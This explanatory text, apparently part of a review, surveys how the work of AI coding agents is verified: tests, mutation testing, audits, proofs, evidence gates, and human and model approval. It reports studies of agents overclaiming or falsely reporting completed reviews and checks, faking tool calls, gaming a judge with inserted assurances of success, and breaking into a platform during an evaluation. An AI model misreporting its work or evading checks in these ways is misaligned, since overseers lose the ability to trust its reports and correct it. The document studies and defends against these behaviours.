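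A team can also use both kinds, with visible tests to guide the agent and others held back to check it. *SpecBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 30 large tasks, ranging from data parsers to operating-system kernels. It focuses on the difference between scoring well on visible tests and meeting the specification, a difference it calls the reward hacking gap.

Hiding tests does not fix their faults. SWE-bench Verified hides its tests, but so many were faulty that OpenAI stopped using it. In the invented example, hiding the tests would raise confidence from 81% back to 91%, but no higher, because wrong patches would still pass 40% of the time.

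To lower that 40%, a team has to find out what its tests miss. Mutation testing does this by planting small faults in the program, one at a time, and running the tests against each altered version, or mutant. The suite has detected the fault if any test fails; otherwise the mutant has survived, and the tests evidently don't depend on the part that changed. Zhong and colleagues borrowed the idea for ImpossibleBench, but altered the tests instead of the program. Lahiri's completeness measure for specifications uses a similar idea.

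In the deletion job, a mutation tool might change the limit from two years to one. The job would still delete the account last logged into three years ago and keep the one logged into last week, so both tests would pass. The surviving mutant would show that no test checks the two-year limit the engineer asked for. Mutation testing should also have exposed the unused options in "less". A mutant that stored the wrong value for one of them would have survived, because nothing in the program used the value.

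The share of surviving mutants is also a rough estimate of how often wrong code passes. It is rough because planted faults are small and mechanical, some do not change the program's behaviour, and real mistakes can be quite different. A tool that alters existing lines could change the login date in many ways, but it would be very unlikely to add a check for telephone orders. Mutation testing can therefore show that the tests detect changes in what the code does, even if the code does the wrong thing.

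### An audit in a fresh context

Someone else, such as another agent, can also check the finished program. The rebuilt Linux programs went through five stages. Agents wrote the checklist and tests in the first stage, the design in the second, and the code in the third. In the fourth, an agent that had not seen the coding agent's history audited the program. It read the code, ran it on selected inputs, and compared it with the manual, the checklist, the tests and the plan. It could accept the program, send it back for repair, or refer an ambiguity in the manual to a person. The fifth stage was a search for security flaws.

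An auditor with a fresh context does not start from the coding agent's assumptions about what it has finished. The audits found many real defects but missed others for a long time. Four rounds of audits missed the eleven dead options in "less". They also missed the absence of an option in the search program "grep", which the original project's own tests had failed to catch too.

Some audit findings were false. One audit of "grep" reported an error in how it handled a negative limit on the number of matches, which the manual defines as no limit. An agent changed the code in response, and in the next audit the auditor reread the manual and reversed the change. Shafique and colleagues conclude that an accepting verdict is not strong evidence that a program is complete.

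Their clearest case is "make", a program that builds other software from its source code. The rebuilt version passed all the tests the agents had written for it and went through more than 20 audit rounds, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and the repairs took about another week. The tests and audits were all based on the same manual, whereas a kernel build succeeds or fails independently of it.

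The mail-order company could have tried something similar by running the deletion job on a copy of the customer database and having someone in customer service read the resulting list. That person would probably have noticed the recent orders beside many of the names.

The ten programs did well in one independent check. Fuzz testing found 24 distinct crashes and hangs across the old and new versions, and only five of them were in the versions written by agents. But looking for crashes and hangs can't detect missing functions, because a program that ignores eleven of its options doesn't crash. Occasionally a limitation prevented a crash. The rebuilt file-transfer program avoided one because it never switched to the user's character encoding, and for the same reason it silently discards accented letters typed at its prompt.

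### What a proof covers

A test covers the inputs that someone chose, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. Such a proof typically shows that if an input meets one stated condition and the program finishes, the result will meet another stated condition. Proving that the program finishes is a separate task.

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, give the example of a loop that adds up the numbers from N down to 1. It starts with a sum of zero, and in each round it adds n to the sum and lowers n by one. The claim is that from any point where the sum is S and the counter is M, the loop will end with a sum of S + M(M+1)/2. One round turns S into S + M and M into M − 1. The claim then predicts a final sum of

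(S + M) + (M − 1)M/2 = S + M(M+1)/2

which is the same total as before. The formula therefore holds through every round, and starting from S = 0 and M = N it gives N(N+1)/2 for any N from zero upwards. No number of tests could establish that.

A computer can check such a proof mechanically, but somebody has to choose the claim. In one experiment, the model GPT-5.6 Luna had to write and prove claims about small programs. For one loop, it twice proved a claim that covered only zero and negative values of N. The proof checker accepted the proofs because the claim was true, but a separate check of which inputs were covered rejected the claim.

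Zhai and colleagues tested this weakness with 12 pairs of packages, each containing a program, a specification and a proof. One package in each pair was sound and the other had a planted defect. All 24 passed the proof checker. In one defective package, an added rule skipped the incorrect code and asserted the required result, much as code can pass a test by treating its input as a special case. GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the packages, found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound versions. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 76%, and planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones.

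Proofs are also still difficult for agents to produce, at least in unfamiliar settings. In a test with 31 small programs where familiar symbols had new meanings, two models each produced acceptable claims and proofs for 15 to 19 of them, depending on the model and the guidance it received.

Even a valid proof does not show that the specification is right. An early specification for splitting text into words recognised only four of the 29 characters that Python treats as white space, so a flawless proof based on it could still be useless for text containing the other 25. For the deletion job, an agent could correctly prove that the program deletes exactly those accounts with no login for two years, and the company would still lose 4,100 customers.

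A proof also depends on assumptions about the environment where the program runs. It needs a mathematical description of the programming language, which can be wrong. An early version of the description for Python gave the remainder of 7 divided by −3 as 1, but Python gives −2. Anyone who relies on the proof has to trust that description, the translation of the program into it, and the checking software.

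Other assumptions concern the live system. The same research group proved that a pause function in Optimism, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, blocks six operations as intended. The proofs assume unlimited "gas", the fee that pays for each step of computation, but real transactions have a gas limit.

A proof of the deletion job would also have to assume that the database records every login. If the company later launched a phone app that stored its logins somewhere else, the program and its proof would stay the same, but the job would start deleting users who used the app every day. Only checks of the live system, including measurements of its failure rate, would reveal such a change.

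## Can the agent's report of its own work be believed?

Developers usually learn from the agent's own report whether the tests passed. They could check the report by reading the trajectory, but few have the time. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 working sessions with a coding agent, which contained 102,233 log records, an average of more than 2,000 per session.

Other agents rely on these reports too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that an agent resuming a long task in a new session depends on the records from earlier sessions. A false claim that gets past the developer may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work reads the report instead of retracing the steps. False claims can also go unchecked within a single run, when an agent hands parts of a job to other agents, called subagents,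 and gets back only their summaries. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that Anthropic acknowledges its model Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

### What counts as an overclaim

Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming as when an agent's final response asserts an action or a level of completion that the evidence in its own context contradicts. In the mail-order case, the agent would have overclaimed if it had reported a trial run on a copy of the customer database without carrying one out. Its report matched the trajectory, although the job was disastrously wrong. An agent can also misreport work it did correctly. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent added four to-do files to the existing six, then reported that there were now 14.

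A hallucination, in the usual sense, is a false statement about the world or about the input, such as a reference to a Python function that doesn't exist. Detecting it may take outside knowledge, whereas an overclaim conflicts with tool records that the agent already has. (An explanation that leaves out the real reason for an action is a different fault again.)

Deception involves an intention to mislead, but a report can be an overclaim with or without one. A developer who merges untested code suffers the same harm whether the agent meant to mislead or not. The intention matters more to anyone trying to prevent further false reports.

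### Reviews that skip files

Smyth and colleagues built a test suite called OverclaimBench, in which agents review a set of files and report on them. Two of the five tasks involve documents: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The other three are a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready to ship. The files for each task fit within what every tested model can take in at once, so no agent had to skip a file for lack of room. The prompts were neutral and asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

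Eight commercial models ran in their makers' harnesses, and four models with publicly available weights ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. That left 1,140 runs.

A file counted as "touched" if a tool call had brought into the agent's context at least one line that appeared in no other file. A search that happened to return one such line was enough, and so was a line that only a subagent had read. This rule is lenient, since an agent could read one such line of every file, claim a complete review and still not count as overclaiming. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of untouched files.

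| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed a file and disclosed the gap | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed a file and left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed a file and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents therefore left some file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those they misled the user, either by a false claim or by silence. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5 misled only through false claims, while Grok 4.6 mostly did so by not mentioning the gap. Silence is arguably the milder fault, but the agents had been asked about scope.

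To test whether false claims of a complete review mattered, the researchers had planted one to four defects in each task. Agents that made such claims missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time otherwise, so the misses came mainly from unread evidence, not from the false claims. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more defects, 76.8%, but their users knew that more checking was needed. These figures pool tasks of unequal difficulty, so the comparison between groups is rough.

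In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them led to more complete reviews. But when a review was incomplete, the Claude models misled users more often with subagents than without them, and the GPT models did so nearly every time either way.

The rates are high partly by design. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and scattered the evidence because simpler tasks did not reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. An agent reviewing three short files would probably do much better.

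### False claims in ordinary work

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled real development sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers of public projects had agreed to share, and took one report from each session. One researcher compared the report's claims with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the result. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

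"Unfaithful" is broader than "overclaimed" here. It covers both claims that go beyond what the records establish and claims that the records contradict. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

The researchers analysed a separate set of 339 false claims to see what the claims were about. They took these from the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had collected, keeping claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded or corrected.

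| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent tested a plug-in with a simulated client and reported that it should start normally. The user's next attempt hung. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 to-do files when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, although nothing it had observed singled out that component. |
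| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged over an hour before the fix existed. |

(Some claims fall into two categories.)

Many of these claims accompanied real work, which makes them harder to spot. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded everything to the wrong branch, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed.

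Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases raise the average. These times exclude the time users spent reading and thinking between messages.

Like Tang and colleagues' figures, the shares in the table cover only errors that someone noticed. The 37.24% isn't limited to noticed errors, but it comes from a similar group of developers. It could also be too low for that sample, because Yang and colleagues kept reports in the total even when they couldn't tell from the surviving records whether some of the claims were true.

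### Work that nobody checked

An agent can also report success without checking and still be right. Khan and K S measured how often agents stop without checking, using 45 sessions, all from the first author's workstation, where GitHub's Copilot agent worked on real projects between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent changed code in 893 episodes.

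A set of rules then searched for any check after the last edit, such as a test, a build, a run of the changed program or a look at the page in a browser. The rules found none in 25.1% of the episodes. To estimate their error rate, the first author inspected 30 episodes with the label "unverified" and 30 with the label "verified". The labels were right in 25 and 29 cases respectively. The corrected share of unverified episodes is

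0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 ≈ 0.234

The first term covers the episodes that the rules correctly flagged, and the second adds those they wrongly passed. The 95% confidence interval around this 23.4% is wide, from 17.1% to 35.7%, because the audits were small. An early version of the rules gave 42.1%, largely because it didn't recognise the agent's most common check, which was to run what it had changed. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks.

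The agent also kept a to-do list. It marked 322 items as completed after editing, 186 of them (57.8%) without a check in between. The figure may be higher than the one for episodes because an agent can tick off several items and then run one check at the end, too late to count for any of them. It also lacks the correction for labelling errors.

These are not rates of false reporting, since unchecked code may work and the agent may never have claimed to check it. The rules also miss anything the developer tested by hand, but they count a failed test as verification because they record only that a check ran. The study, which Khan and K S call a pilot, covers one developer and one product, so it shows that the gap exists and can be large, but not how common it is elsewhere.

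### Why the rates differ

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build new agents, extend existing ones or improve their scores, based on written requirements. They then compared the final reports on new and improved agents with the builder's trajectory, the delivered files and the feedback the builder had received. This record contradicted 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both trial cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

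Nine of the 40 reports in which the agent claimed completion conflicted with the record, but none of the 21 in which it admitted partial completion or failure did. If the nine contradictions had been scattered at random over all 61 reports, such a split would occur less than 2% of the time. This is some reason to believe an agent that admits failure. But 21 reports is a small sample, and the true rate of contradiction among such reports could still be as high as 13%. These reports also claim less, so there is less in them to contradict.

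Wang and colleagues did not count a report as false merely because the delivered agent later failed its evaluation. Only three of the 50 new agents scored above 50 out of 100, so at least 20 of the 23 reports announcing a finished new agent described an agent that scored 50 or less. The record contradicted six reports, so in most of these cases the agent performed poorly but the report did not conflict with anything the builder had seen.

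| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a complete review, or silence about the gap | Reviews that missed a file | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one contradicted or unsupported claim | Sampled work reports | 37.24% |
| Khan and K S | No check after the last edit | Episodes that changed code | 23.4% |
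| Khan and K S | No check between edit and completion | Completed to-do items | 57.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claim of completion that the record contradicts | Final reports on new or improved agents | 14.8% |

The 80.4% figure is the highest because it leaves out every review that touched all the files, and because the tasks were meant to be laborious. Yang and colleagues count a report if it contains even one bad claim, so their figure depends on how long the reports are. Wang and colleagues' figure is low partly because they counted only outright contradictions about completion. Khan and K S did not compare the wording of reports with anything. So none of these numbers is the chance that a given sentence in a report is false, and their order is weak evidence of which agents are more honest.

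### Possible causes

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of success. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't tell a real review from a claimed one, a confident report scores as high as doing the review would, and admitting the review wasn't done may score lower. On a long and tedious task, it also takes far less effort to claim the work is finished than to finish it.

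They did not test this explanation. The most direct support they cite comes from OpenAI, which blamed an earlier model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI could inspect the training, so its account deserves some weight, but it covers only that model, o3. The company also reported reducing the problem by training o3 on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps honesty about impossible tasks doesn't carry over to tasks that are merely long, or perhaps OpenAI trained the newer models differently.

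Alternatively, the training tasks may have been easy enough for models to do all the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would show only later, on harder tasks. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. No direct evidence supports it here, and it predicts much the same reports as the first explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with different graders and tasks.

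Lack of ability seems a weaker explanation. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as less capable ones to mislead users after an incomplete review. Yang and colleagues' examples suggest that a more mundane factor also contributes. Like people, agents often run a narrow check that succeeds and infer a much broader result from it.

Asking the agent is unlikely to settle whether its reports can be believed. *Nidus* (2026), which describes a system for controlling AI-assisted engineering, reports that an agent marked features as "passed" when it had never tested them. The paper also quotes an agent's assessment of itself, "I optimize for speed over correctness." That is consistent with the false entries, but it is also an agent's report about itself.

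### Checking reports against trajectories

An overclaim conflicts with the trajectory, so another model can look for the conflict. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra to do this. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the trajectory, and returns a verdict with the supporting evidence. Its instructions draw on the four kinds of false claim.

The researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from their sampled reports. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught only 59.71% of them, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, compared with 80.42% for the simple prompt. Macro-F1 combines misses and false alarms and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims.

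FaithDetector misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. Some of its false alarms come from being too strict. For example, it flagged an agent's report that an installation had created a certain file because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, although a successful installation normally creates it. Yang and colleagues recommend using the tool to support a reviewer, not to replace one.

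They also warn against training agents just to satisfy a detector, because the agents may learn to evade it. In a system they cite, a model that simulated tool output learned to insert assurances of success, which raised the judge's scores without improving accuracy. Penalising only false claims would also make the safest report one that claims almost nothing. They propose comparing an overstated, an accurate and an over-cautious report of the same work, so that an agent also loses marks for hiding progress.

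The trajectory itself must also be genuine. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR's investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A detector could mistake faked calls for real ones unless the harness keeps its own record where the agent can't access it.

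### Gates that require evidence

A team can also stop relying on the agent's report for certain decisions. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) treats labels such as "tested", "reviewed" and "ready to merge" as mere claims until evidence supports them. That evidence has to be fresh, mechanically checkable and tied to the current state of the source code. A task can move to the next stage only through a gate, a rule that a program enforces.

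Suppose the agent tests the deletion job, changes one more line and reports that all tests pass. The test record can include a digest of the code, a short string computed from the code that changes if the code does. The gate computes the digest of the current code and, if it differs from the recorded one, withholds the label "tested" until the tests run again. A gate like this would probably have caught GPT-5.6 Sol's claim about a final program it had never run.

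The agent must not be able to supply the evidence itself. After the fabricated test results, *Nidus* had the server compute a digest of the test files so that agents never handle the digest. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a gate outside the agent that verifies who signed the evidence and whether the logs it cites are unchanged. On GitHub, such a gate must report a failure when evidence is missing, because a "skipped" or "neutral" result satisfies a required check. The rules of *Assay* (2026), a similar system, forbid anyone from reviewing their own claims. They also block a change if fewer tests ran than before, unless a person has approved the exception.

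There is little evidence yet of how well gates work in practice. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes one production deployment in which the workflow stopped instead of reusing an approval and test results from an earlier version, but acknowledges that its evidence is limited. A gate can also be too strict. *LoopSkill* (2026) points out that a gate that rejected every request would never let a bad change through but would be useless. A fair evaluation therefore has to count the good work a gate blocks as well as the bad.

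Even a well-run gate checks only what its rules require. *Proof-or-Stop* uses "proof" to mean evidence that the gate accepts under stated assumptions about what to trust, not a demonstration that the program is correct. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) describes a repair system that ties test results to the exact code, but doing so does not fix an inadequate test oracle. The deletion job would have passed because its tests ran on the final version.

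Gates also do little for the parts of a report that are not status labels. No routine test can confirm an agent's explanation of why an audio player was silent. A gate for file reviews could require every file to appear in the tool record, but an agent could pass it by reading one line of each file.

For such claims, Yang and colleagues suggest changing the report itself so that each claim of success names the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. The agent in the mail-order case could have written, "I tested two accounts, one with a recent login and one without. I did not test any other kind of activity." That might have led the colleague to ask about customers who order by telephone. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether such reports change what readers decide.

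## What does a human approval show?

The colleague who approved the deletion job left a record of her account name, the time and the code version. This record shows that someone using her account pressed a button. A digital signature would tie the approval more firmly to her and to that version, but it would not show what she had read or thought. The approval could mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

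| What the approval may mean | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| She saw the change | A record of which files she opened and for how long |
| She understood it | A correct answer to "What happens to a customer who never logs in?" |
| She judged it acceptable | A comment with her reasons, or the rule she applied |
| She took responsibility for it | A company policy on what an approver answers for, and the power to refuse |

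Any of these can be true without the others. The colleague saw the code and probably understood it, since it was short and clear. She judged it a good implementation of the request, but she may not have thought it was her job to judge what "inactive" should mean. A manager who signs off a release may take responsibility for code he has never opened. And if the lost customers sue, the colleague may get the blame whatever she meant by approving the code.

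### Four points at which a person can intervene

| Point | What the person sees | How often they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A description of what the agent intends to do | Usually once per task |
| Tool call | Typically one command or file name | Dozens or hundreds of times a day |
| Finished change | The changed lines, test results and work report | At least once per pull request |
| Release | A trial copy of the software, or only a list of passed checks | Once per release, or never if deployment is automatic |

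The plan would have been the best place to catch the misreading, because the login test might have appeared there in plain words. Permission prompts would not have helped, since the agent only needed permission to write some files and run two tests, and the finished program deleted the customer records without asking for confirmation.

Users seem to treat plans differently from commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must come from the content, since plans involve choices users may dislike, while most commands are routine. But plans also give the user more information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes carry the most information, while most approval prompts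 in real products show a raw command on a single line.

An agent can still depart from a plan that a person has approved. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 51% had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested. Sixty-five percent wanted the agent itself to stop before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when the instructions were ambiguous.

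### Approving one command after another

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. These figures don't prove inattention, because a careful user would also accept nearly all of a long series of harmless commands. Measuring attention requires slipping in a command that the user should refuse.

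Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that screens each command and can block it, stopped 89% of the same commands.

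Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why automatic checking would become the default. The testers worked in a mock environment, where they had no files of their own to lose. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. The rate was only 17% even before the testers had seen many prompts, so fatigue can't be the whole problem.

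Sometimes the approval prompt doesn't contain what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions without any prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

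*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better prompts help. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

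Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. They saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
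| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers made fewer mistakes when they had more information, but took about twice as long. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Reviewers at work would probably do worse than these volunteers, because they might see one bad request in a thousand rather than six in twelve, and so have less reason to be alert.

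Being careful with code doesn't seem to make people careful with commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who said they carefully read most or all of the agent's code also said they often let at least one kind of action through without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to report doing this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjustment for how much they used agents. These are self-reports, and the survey can't establish what causes the pattern, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would help.

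Users could instead write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review in a study where 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent work. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the users' rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

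### Twice as many pull requests

People reviewing a finished change have more information than people approving a single command, but agents also give them more changes to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were each opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

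The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. We would expect this if reviewers had run out of time for careful review, although someone who approves without commenting may have read every line.

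The merge rate barely changed, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since code that visibly broke things should have led to more reversals and repairs.

It is much weaker evidence that quality held up. A steady merge rate does little to show quality when the reviews that decide what merges have become more lenient. A revert is counted only if someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change, and the revert share can fall just because total volume grows. Both measures miss undetected defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain, as He and colleagues also point out. The deletion job would have counted as a successful merge with no revert until somebody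 noticed the missing customers.

Reviewers at this company were no more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. For the same author, month and size of change, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. They were also no less likely to get a human review. Review of all code became less thorough as volume grew.

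Public projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate for pull requests with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use.

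A missing review record is ambiguous too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.38% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, but notes that maintainers may have inspected some of them without leaving a comment.

### Do people understand what they accept?

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent users produced more accurate programs but did much worse (by more than 0.8 standard deviations) on questions about their own code.

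The way students accepted the agent's edits may have affected their scores. The six who let edits through automatically by sending another prompt averaged 61.5% on the questions, and the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 77.7%. The second group already knew more about web programming, so careful acceptance may not explain the difference. Even that group scored below the average chatbot user. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. Nobody had warned the students about the questions, and a professional who reads code to approve it may well understand more.

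Few experiments directly measure how many faults people find in agent-written code. An eye-tracking study cited by Salerno and colleagues found that developers look longer at code labelled as written by a language model but don't review it more thoroughly overall. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code, three with planted bugs, under randomly assigned labels. The code author's seniority biased their ratings, but disclosure of AI use did not. Reviewers may therefore rate the same agent-written code differently depending on whether it is submitted under a principal engineer's name or a junior's.

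People may also show automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves. Passed tests or a confidently worded work report could easily lead a reviewer to do this. But none of these experiments isolates automation bias, and a reviewer short of time would behave in much the same way.

### A healthcare platform whose operator did not read the code

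*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which the approver can't read code at all. A woman without formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, with scheduling, payroll and support for note-taking. One agent wrote the code, and others reviewed it without seeing the first agent's conversation.

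She kept control over a few decisions. She approved or revised the proposed approach before the agent wrote any code, and she tried each change on a private trial copy called a staging system. Nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval. She also decided which lessons the agents could add to the rulebook they read at the start of every session. File permissions and the design of the system kept the practice's real data out of the agents' reach. Her approval of a release meant that she had judged the software's behaviour acceptable and taken responsibility for putting it into use, but it couldn't mean that she had understood the code.

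This worked well for things she could see, such as a page or a scheduling step. For the rest she depended on automated checks, several of which gave misleading results. Some backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had taken place but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so it would have shown 100% if ninety of a hundred checks had passed and the other ten had never run. In the most serious incident, a monitor classified a long-running task as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

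She learned to test her checks by recreating a fault and confirming that the check failed. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with established security standards and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That shows her checks addressed most of the right topics, but not that they worked.

The study is based on two interviews with the operator, in June and August 2026, and six months of project records. The interviews are good evidence of how she worked and what she thought she controlled, and the records help confirm the failures she described. Neither source can reveal failures that nobody noticed, or show whether her method led to fewer defects than another would have. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that her account may be too favourable because she built both the platform and its controls. They don't claim that the platform was secure or met health-privacy law.

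### Review by other models

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that teams should stop relying on people to inspect agent-written code. It argues that people catch surface problems but often miss deep logical errors, and that the queue for human review cancels out the speed gained by using agents. A model can review every commit without getting tired.

There is some evidence for this. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on real bugs, half of which people had found before the code was merged and half only afterwards. The five leading findings from Claude Opus 5 covered 79.6% of the first half and 64.2% of the second. So the model found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that had slipped past human reviewers, but missed about a fifth of those that people had caught. (The benchmark credits humans with 50%, but only because of how its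 makers chose the bugs.)

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been correct but not worth the effort to implement.

A model's approval can be as ambiguous as a person's. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 at its high effort setting accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have decided that the task didn't require the behaviour in question. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of its command checker let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

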